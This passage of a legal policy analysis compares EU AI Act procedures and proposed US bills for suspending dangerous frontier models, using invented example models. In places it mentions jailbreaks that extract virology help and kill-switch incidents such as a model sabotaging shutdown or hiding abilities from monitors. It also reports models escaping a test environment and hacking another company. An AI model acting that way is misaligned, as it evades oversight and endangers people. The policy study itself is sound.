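The AI Office then has two weeks to start using its powers or close the alert. It can delay this deadline by asking for more information, because the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

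The panel's main difficulty is getting evidence, because it can't demand anything directly from a developer. If a third of the panel backs the request, a rapporteur, the member the Commission puts in charge of a task, can ask the Commission to request documents. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without them and that the request goes no further than necessary. If the Commission agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see what the developer sends.

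This protects trade secrets, but if an alert relied on confidential transcripts, the voting rule means that at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have read them. The panel can avoid this problem by using published research or tests that its members run themselves, and perhaps it usually will.

The rules also provide for paying members for tasks the AI Office requests. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but apparently without pay. Alerts matter most when the AI Office has missed something or doesn't want to act, and in those cases they would depend on experts volunteering their spare time.

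### From documents to recall

The European Commission can ask a developer for documents even if it has received no alert and suspects nothing. *Article 91* lets it request the documentation that developers must keep and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission already receives the safety reports that developers file under the EU's Code of Practice. If those reports contain only averages, "any additional information" looks broad enough to cover transcripts and failed runs. A developer that sends incomplete or misleading material risks a fine.

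Testing the model itself is subject to slightly stricter conditions. *Article 92* of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the Board. The office can do this to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the information already gathered is "insufficient", or to investigate the systemic risks of a model that already has systemic-risk status. In either case, the office does not first have to believe that the model is probably dangerous.

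The procedural rules of July 2026 make this a strong power. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It may set minimum speeds, which matter if testers want to run thousands of attempts. It can also order the developer to switch off logs of the tests, because a developer could use them to learn which questions worried the Commission and fix the model's answers to only those questions.

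With this access, officials could run both tests in the Alder example, with the safeguards off and with them on. They could also try training the model further, which an outside evaluator with an ordinary account can't do.

The Commission may hire independent experts for the evaluation. It must consider their ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to their appointment. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Neither set of rules specifically excludes an expert who voted for the alert that led to the evaluation. A developer could fairly complain about being tested by someone who had already called its model a risk.

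The next step after the evaluation is *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk, such as a better filter, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". This is the most demanding requirement in the sequence, because the Commission must have tested the model and the concern must be both serious and supported by evidence.

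Article 93 lists restriction, withdrawal and recall in a separate point that sets no evidence threshold. Read literally, the article would let the Commission request a recall without having run an evaluation, though the Commission couldn't request a milder measure, such as a better filter, on the same evidence.

A recall without an evaluation seems unlikely to survive a serious challenge. EU authorities must act proportionately, and officials would struggle to call a recall "necessary" if they hadn't considered whether a filter would be enough. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* mentions withdrawal straight after risk reduction "in the case of identified systemic risks", which gives some support for reading the two together. A sensible counterargument is that if every recall required an evaluation, a developer could protect a dangerous model by refusing to let the Commission test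 it. A court might accept a recall without an evaluation when the developer has refused testing, and reject it in most other cases.

A developer that ignores a measure requested under Article 93 can face a fine. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

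Many cases may end in a deal before then. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", and if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and close the case. Anthropic's three commitments to the US Commerce Department worked in a similar way. The European rules are more explicit about what would reopen a case, such as a broken promise, misleading information from the developer or a significant change in the model's risks.

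### Acting in a hurry

This process could take months. In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the procedural rules lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs both a risk of "serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on a first look at the evidence the developer seems to have broken the Act.

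This is the closest European equivalent to the order against Anthropic, but it requires officials to name a rule that the developer appears to have broken. Suppose the Amazon researchers' report had reached the AI Office in September 2026. Fear of a jailbroken Fable would not have been enough, but officials could probably have found a rule to cite. The developer of a model with systemic risk must reduce that risk, so they could argue that Anthropic had breached this duty by using a filter that users could bypass. The condition would be much harder to meet against a developer that had no such duty.

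The legal basis for interim measures may also be open to challenge. Parliament and the Council wrote Article 93, under which the Commission requests measures. The Commission wrote Article 5(3), using provisions that allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining procedures. A developer could argue that a power to ban a product overnight is more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it have a model withdrawn, and that the new rule only sets out how to do so quickly.

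Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of test data. The developer can see the documents the findings are based on, and its outside lawyers and technical experts normally get the rest of the file unredacted, apart from the authorities' internal papers. But the Commission can order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, so a developer might lose its market before it sees the evidence.

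### A model just under the line

Suppose a developer trains a model called Rowan with 9.5 × 10^24 operations, 5% below the threshold. An outside evaluator gives it the same 100 virology questions as Alder. With its filters off, Rowan answers 58 correctly, compared with 40 for working virologists. Several members of the scientific panel think Rowan could help someone make a biological weapon.

Rowan's developer hasn't notified the Commission and may believe it didn't need to. It could be wrong, because the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, and the computing threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. If the developer's own tests showed that Rowan matched the most advanced models, it should have notified the Commission regardless of the threshold. But if Rowan is average at everything except virology, the developer has a good defence.

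The panel votes 34 to 26 for an alert. An alert is easy to justify because the panel needs only reason to suspect a concrete risk, and the model can be any size. Within two weeks, the AI Office decides to act and asks the developer for its biology test results. The developer may not have any, because the duty to evaluate a model for systemic risk applies only to models with systemic-risk status, which Rowan doesn't have.

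The Commission may not be able to run its own tests on Rowan, because its power to investigate systemic risks covers only models that already have systemic-risk status. The AI Office could instead justify testing as a compliance check, since the developer might have broken its duty to notify. It could also cite Article 90, which allows the Commission, after an alert, to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". The developer would answer that an alert doesn't remove the limits on each power.

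The safer course is to designate Rowan first and evaluate it afterwards, even though the evaluation would supply the best evidence on whether the designation was right. Without it, the Commission would have only the evaluator's 58 correct answers, whatever documents the developer had sent, and the Annex XIII criteria. Those criteria suit a model like Rowan badly. If it has few users, modest autonomy and no special tools, its dangerous virology capability may be the only argument for designation, and the developer will point out that the Act calls for an overall assessment.

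If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer takes on the duties that come with the status. The Commission can demand the weights and run its own tests. If the tests confirm the outside result and show that the filters are easy to bypass, officials have a strong case for "serious and substantiated concern" and can request better filters. If the developer was about to publish the weights, officials could ask it not to. They could still request a recall after publication, but that would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

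If the danger looked too urgent for all this, the Commission would have two options, both with drawbacks. It could order interim measures, but these require an apparent infringement, and before designation the only likely one is the missing notification. Or it could immediately use Article 93 to request Rowan's withdrawal as "necessary and appropriate", since the relevant point doesn't mention systemic-risk status or an evaluation. Withdrawal would then face the fewest formal obstacles despite being the harshest measure. A cautious Commission lawyer would probably advise designating Rowan first, even if that took several weeks.

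### National authorities and risky AI systems

For most AI systems, the decision starts with a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products are safe and lawful. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, if the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must tell the responsible company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market.

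A suspicion of danger therefore only starts an investigation, and the outcome depends on whether the authority finds that the system breaks the rules. Article 80 deals with developers who wrongly classify their own system as not high-risk. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the authority can order the company to deal with the risk, and the Commission then reviews whether the order was justified.

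National authorities get less access than the Commission does when it tests a model. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must give them its documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can have the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements and tests based on the other material have proved insufficient. If an authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information the Office considers relevant.

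A ban in one member state can lead to restrictions in the others. The authority that imposed it must notify the Commission and the other member states, describing the risk, the breach and the company's arguments. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply in their countries, which they can do without repeating any tests.

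According to activeMind.legal's *Article 81*, if another state objects or the Commission thinks the ban breaks EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides within six months of the original notification whether the ban is justified. The article requires a state to lift a ban that the Commission finds unjustified. Nothing in Article 79 suspends the ban in the meantime, so a company with a good case could be shut out of one country for about six months.

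The 2026 amendment took many well-known products out of this procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone now supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and the courts. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise Anthropic's Claude chatbot, while a national authority would still supervise a hiring tool that another company had built on Claude.

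The AI Office can open an investigation into a system it supervises if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules, and must publish the decision. If the company still doesn't comply, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily turnover.

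The amendment is carelessly drafted and leaves two standards for national authorities referring such cases to the AI Office. Article 75 requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach, while the new Article 75a requires only "reason to suspect" one. Whether the AI Office refuses a request might depend on which provision it applies. Article 75 is stricter, but it at least gives the authority a right to a reply within four months.

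For now, authorities have few rules to enforce by this route. The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. An authority that suspected a hiring tool of marking down women could start an evaluation today, but the Act's main requirements for such a tool do not yet apply.

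The Act's bans on particular practices already apply, and since 2 December 2026 they have also covered AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. An authority can act against an app that its developer intended for this purpose. It can also act against a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. To prove the second case, investigators would have to generate the images repeatedly, record how they did it, and show what the developer could have done to prevent the images. Other states would have 30 days to object to an authority's ban on a system, and the Commission would have to settle any dispute within 60 days of the original notification.

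## Acting under the proposed US statutes

The United States has no law like the EU AI Act, but members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the government stop a frontier model. The most detailed proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would give the Commerce Secretary roughly the power that Howard Lutnick found in export law in June, but would require written reasons, deadlines and a hearing. Other proposals would give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security or a federal judge.

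By early December 2026, there was no sign that any of the proposed statutes had become law. As of September, the U.S. House record for the FRONTIER Act showed only that the bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two committees the same day. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

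### One model under section 8

Suppose that Alder, the invented virology model, took more than 10^26 operations to train and that its developer is large enough to need an IVO. Alder has been on sale for months when somebody posts a new jailbreak on a public forum. The IVO tries it and gets useful answers to 50 of the 100 laboratory questions, where earlier testers got 3. Counting from the day the Secretary acts, the case could run like this:

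| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −4 | The IVO determines that Alder poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| −1 | The IVO's 72 hours for telling the Secretary run out |
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order and Alder goes offline |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing, which it does |
| 20 | The developer finishes a new filter and applies to have the order lifted |
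| 34 | Deadline for answering that application; the Secretary refuses it |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing decision; the Secretary upholds the order |
| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 43 | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order |
| 53 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
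| 222 | Latest date on which a first renewal can lapse |

Section 8 of the House bill lets the Secretary issue the provisional order on a "preliminary determination" that Alder presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce doesn't have to test anything first, but the order must describe the circumstances that create the danger, give its preliminary basis, set a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting it. It must also describe any fix the developer could make to remove the danger. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic would not have met these requirements, because it contained no facts about the danger.

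The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem, which the bill calls an "opportunity to cure". The Secretary can skip this step if the risk is too imminent, but must then explain why in writing and offer the developer that chance promptly afterwards. Secretaries could easily come to use this exception routinely, since every order under section 8 concerns an imminent risk. The bill also sets no minimum notice period, so a Secretary could give a developer two hours and argue that this was enough.

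In Alder's case, anyone can already use the jailbreak, which is a good reason to skip the warning. If nobody but the IVO knew about it, a day's notice would do little harm and might lead to a new filter without a shutdown.

The order's wording would affect who could test a repair to Alder. An order against "internal use" could stop the developer's own staff from testing it. An order against deployment alone wouldn't, and outside testers would also keep their access, because the bill doesn't count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. The June order, by contrast, cut off the UK AI Security Institute's access.

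Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order covers any model made by modifying Alder's weights, even under a new name, and any later model trained in substantial part on Alder's outputs. A safer, retrained Alder therefore stays under the order until the Secretary lifts it. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. It would not bind an unconnected foreign laboratory that had copied Alder's outputs.

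### The hearing and the 45-day limit

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer but makes the final decision, so the official who took Alder offline also decides whether that was justified. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it.

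The deadlines protect the developer more than the hearing does. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any hearing request. If Commerce hasn't decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can no longer issue a final one. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, so Commerce would have to let Alder back on sale.

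A developer can shorten the process by applying early. The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the developer applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order is issued. Waiting until day 10 gives the developer more time to run tests, but Alder could stay offline for another week.

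No court can review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the statute itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary withdraws the order on day 30, no judge will consider whether the evidence was good enough. The June order ended the same way.

The public might not see the reasons either. Section 8 requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders or refusals to lift one. Customers would notice that Alder was no longer available, and section 8 does not stop the developer from publishing the order.

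Four congressional committees would receive every order within three days, with its basis and any technical assessment, and a notice within seven days of the order ending. The Secretary would also have to report twice a year on all orders and the outcome of each hearing. These documents should be unclassified as far as practicable, but they may include a classified annex.

### The finding behind a final order

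To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a full finding that Alder presents an imminent catastrophic risk and state the factual basis and main reasons in writing. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

The finding must include a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding", and Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who never publishes a method for measuring biological risk can therefore suspend Alder without a technical assessment. This is a poor incentive, because publishing a method obliges the Secretary to follow it. The condition does have a practical justification, since some dangers have no agreed methods and a strict requirement could block an order against a new one. But the bill could have required the Secretary to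 publish methods for familiar dangers, such as biological weapons, by a fixed date.

The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for IVO assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and a developer might argue that these count as published methods. The Secretary could answer that they are the Under Secretary's rules for judging a company's precautions, not methods for deciding whether a particular model is about to cause a catastrophe.

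A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts. Alder could stay offline for years, but Commerce would have to justify this about four times a year.

The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or partly, if the developer meets the stated criteria or if Alder would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The second condition stops the Secretary from prolonging an order by setting impossible criteria. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, which is faster than the hearing. However, the bill places the burden of proof on the Secretary only at the hearing, so the developer would probably have to show in its application that its new filter works. If the Secretary refuses, the Secretary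 can summarily reject a second application that contains no new facts.

A developer that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so running Alder through a 45-day provisional order could cost $450 million. Willful violators face up to ten years in prison. Once the order is final, the developer can't defend itself in penalty proceedings by arguing that the order was invalid. It has to sue to overturn the order, and Alder stays offline in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise.

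### The ban on other federal action

The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal body or official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing any other order on that ground could sue immediately. This right to sue would be a bigger change than the hearing, because Anthropic did not have it on the evening of June 12.

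But the ban might not have helped Anthropic. It covers an action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence instead. A future Secretary could cite the same grounds. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was different, which is difficult when the letter gives no facts.

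Section 8's ban on using other laws could also leave a developer with fewer protections when its model is less dangerous. If officials thought a model could cause 20 deaths, neither section 8 nor its ban would apply, so they could try export controls, with no hearing and no 45-day limit. Congress could solve this by extending the ban to any restriction based on what a model can do, but that would also remove powers the government may need for threats below the bill's threshold.

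The ban applies only to federal bodies. The bill separately bars states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, but its list of barred state actions doesn't include orders to shut down a model.

### Referrals without a duty to act

An IVO "shall" refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but the Secretary "may" issue an order. The Secretary could receive the IVO's report on Alder and do nothing, without explaining why or even replying. There are reasons not to make an order automatic: the IVO could be wrong, Commerce could know that the jailbreak no longer works, and a private company shouldn't be able to switch off its client's product alone. Requiring the Secretary to answer in writing would prevent silence without making orders automatic. The EU already sets its AI Office a deadline for dealing with alerts from the scientific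 panel.

The IVO's duty to refer also applies only if the developer has failed to achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that expected Alder to speed up vaccine research enormously could conclude that the benefits were greater, and would then have no duty to report the danger. The Secretary could still issue an order, since section 8 doesn't mention benefits, but might never hear about the jailbreak.

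Only the largest developers, probably about five companies, need an IVO. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting a lower size threshold that Anthropic proposed. If a smaller company trained a dangerous frontier model, no outside body would have a duty to warn the Secretary. The company would have to report critical safety incidents itself, but a virology score doesn't count as one. The Secretary could still suspend the model if somebody else supplied the evidence.

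The bill also includes no money for the new Under Secretary's work, apart from fees that large developers would pay to cover the cost of registration. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Under Secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports, register developers and license IVOs. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. Congress often funds new offices through separate spending bills, so this one could still get money. But an office with a handful of staff couldn't repeat the IVO's tests on Alder within 45 days, and the Secretary's finding would then depend on evidence that Commerce hadn't checked.

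### The House kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the day the FRONTIER Act appeared. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down completely. It covers AI systems that would take more than $100 million of computing to train, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

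The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require the ability to shut down an AI system, although any shutdown order depends on it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees this ability (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

The kill switch bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred.

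Some covered incidents are disasters, such as unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Others could serve as early warnings, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, this last type covers many minor malfunctions, though the Secretary's response must be proportionate.

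Homeland Security couldn't act against Alder on day 0, however alarming the new score, because the IVO got its 50 answers in a test and the bill excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Even outside a test, a user tricking a model into answering a question doesn't fit the definitions easily. The bill is mainly about losing control of an AI system, and it is weak against people who misuse one.

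The testing exclusion could cause trouble even in a loss-of-control case. A week before the bill's introduction, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had hacked it. The agent ran on OpenAI models that had broken out of their test environment. OpenAI said this happened "during an internal evaluation", and could argue that it was therefore not a covered incident. Homeland Security could reply that an attack on another company isn't part of a structured test, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. Homeland Security's argument seems better, but Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

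A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the text doesn't require a final order first. A judge could therefore review the case much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't oblige the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. A company that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

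The two House bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law can authorise action on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly refers to section 8, and the kill switch bill doesn't. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to a past incident, but it would probably not shut down a model unless it feared another. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could challenge a shutdown order on this basis.

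Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, according to a press item from his office. The company can't shut down those copies. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have the same practical limit once a model's weights were public.

### The Senate proposals

The terms of the main Senate draft are known only from press reports. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published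 no text by September 14 and were still discussing how much power the government should have, so the terms may have changed since.

The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of those steps. This could make a considerable difference to Alder, because the developer would have to show that it had been careful even if the Secretary had not first shown that the model was dangerous. The reports don't explain whether failing to provide this proof would be enough to block a release, or what standard of proof would apply.

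Senators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts on testing. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on September 29, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

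An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The ban would depend on whether a developer took part, not on how dangerous its model was. Alder's developer would break the law if it withheld material that the testers requested, whatever Alder's score. If it cooperated and Alder did badly, the ban would not apply. The department would instead use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

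This makes a violation much easier to prove than under the FRONTIER Act and would produce evidence that other laws could use, but it is much less useful in an emergency. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, which may be this one or a successor.

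### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026 that it was circulating its own draft bill, which is also known only from press reports. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Commerce could suspend a model only with an order from the federal district court in Washington, and no other federal department or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators from a Commerce registry would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat, as IVOs would under the FRONTIER Act.

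Anthropic drafted rules for its own regulation, which is a reason to read the text closely. It also has a particular reason to want a judge involved, since Commerce took two of its models offline without one. But the draft would give the government a power over frontier models that no current statute clearly provides, and its casualty and damage thresholds are about the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's authorship doesn't show that a judge is the wrong person to decide.

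If press accounts are accurate, Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a narrower power to block AI models than the company's earlier policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic told reporters that the bill represents that framework, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). As The Next Web described the framework, governments could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The draft reportedly requires an imminent risk, which is harder to show. The framework also listed four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates its own research. Press accounts of the draft mention only the first three. Anthropic might have narrowed the power to match the FRONTIER Act and win votes, but the narrower version also suits a company that would be subject to it.

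### Agency first or court first

The proposals that depend on a finding about a model or an incident divide the work between officials and judges in different ways:

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (full text) | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, at first only on a preliminary view | After a final order |
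| AI Kill Switch Act (full text) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | When the company petitions after the order |
| Senate draft (press reports) | The government; the official is unclear | The model is unsafe; details unsettled | When the developer challenges the block |
| Anthropic's draft (press reports) | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent threat of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Before the suspension |

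If an agency acts first, Alder stays offline until the developer wins its challenge or the order ends, but if a court acts first, Alder stays online until the government persuades a judge. The choice therefore depends on whether it would be worse to keep a safe model offline or to leave a dangerous one online, and on how long the mistake would last.

The best argument for letting the agency act first is speed, since the jailbreak is already public. But federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. It is unclear from the press reports whether Anthropic's draft would use this procedure. Another argument is that Commerce may have classified information and scientists who can interpret Alder's answers, while a district judge may never have seen an AI evaluation.

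Going to court first would mainly change the evidence that Commerce collects. To get an order against Alder, Commerce's lawyers would need the transcripts of the 50 answers, a virologist to explain why they matter, and some reason to think a textbook wouldn't be just as useful. They would need all this before the model went offline. In June, a judge might have approved the order for Fable 5, whose filters were in question, but not for Mythos 5.

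This protection may be weaker than it sounds. A judge who hears only from the government, late in the evening, about a possible massacre may well sign whatever Commerce has submitted. The judge would also be unlikely to spot a flawed test without an expert on the developer's side. Quick court approval could then make a poor order look more reliable than it is.

The best choice may depend on what the developer is about to do. If it plans to publish Alder's weights tonight, the agency should probably be able to stop it, because nobody can undo the release and a short delay does little harm. If the release is a month away, the agency has time to ask a judge. The hardest case is a model that millions of people already use, since shutting it down by mistake does immediate harm, but delaying a necessary shutdown might do far more.

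For that case, Congress could let Commerce suspend a model for perhaps ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Neither House bill does this. Adding it to the FRONTIER Act would take only a modest change, since the Act already sends challenges to a single court and directs it to rule quickly. The developer would get an independent decision about five weeks before the provisional order's 45-day limit, and Commerce could still take Alder offline on day 0.

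## Defining the danger that must be shown

An official or judge deciding on a suspension has to compare the facts about a model with a legal definition of danger. The FRONTIER Act uses the term "catastrophic risk", and its definition closely follows the wording of California's law on frontier models, given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York has adopted almost the same definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

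The two states mainly use the definition to decide which risks developers must assess and report, while Congress would use it to decide when an official can switch a model off. A vague word does little harm in a reporting rule, because a cautious company can write a longer report, but in a suspension order it could determine whether a company loses its main product for months.

### Counting the victims and the damage

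The threshold of "more than 50 people" counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it. Exactly 50 victims would not meet it, although the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan loosely says "50+". An early draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the same figure for New York's original law. SB 53's findings don't explain the choice of 50, and probably no evidence could show that it is the right number.

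The alternative is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, such as data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. If hackers destroyed $200 million of a bank's equipment and records, and its market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count.

All of this must arise from a single incident. Suppose 30 people who don't know each other use a model to make poisons, and each kills three victims. The model has contributed to 90 deaths, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The bill doesn't define "incident". A virus that spreads from one release is presumably one incident, and perhaps a malicious program that copies itself through 3,000 companies is too. A gang's attacks on a different hospital every week for a year are harder to classify.

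The EU's definition would cover the poisoners more easily. Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must be able to spread at scale, but the definition sets no minimum number of victims. Having no minimum makes it easier to cover harms that build up gradually, but harder for a developer to predict what the Commission will count.

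| | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | A "significant impact", with no figure |
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, if the help is not publicly available | The same weapons except cyber, if the help is "expert-level" | No list in the definition |
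| Gradual harm to rights or society | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Main use of the definition | Deciding whether an official can suspend a model | Deciding what developers must assess and report | Deciding which models carry extra duties and when the Commission can ask for measures |

### What the model must contribute

Under the American definitions, the harm must also come from the model helping somebody make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

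The federal bill's addition of cyber weapons matters because the state laws don't cover a person using a model to write an attack program. Their weapons clause leaves out cyber weapons, and their clause on unsupervised conduct doesn't apply when a person is in charge. Officials issued the June order against Anthropic because they feared people would use Fable to hack, so the state definitions would not have covered that danger. The FRONTIER Act's definition could have, if officials had been able to show a material risk of a large enough attack.

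"Materially contribute" means the model doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. A terrorist group might already have a virus sample, a laboratory and a half-trained biologist, and need Alder only to work out why its cultures keep dying.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) supports taking those other causes into account. Makers of lead additives for petrol argued that the agency had to show that the lead from car exhausts was dangerous by itself. People also absorb lead from food, and some children absorb it from old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from. The court let the agency consider what exhaust added to the total. A Commerce Secretary could likewise judge Alder's help together with everything the group already has.

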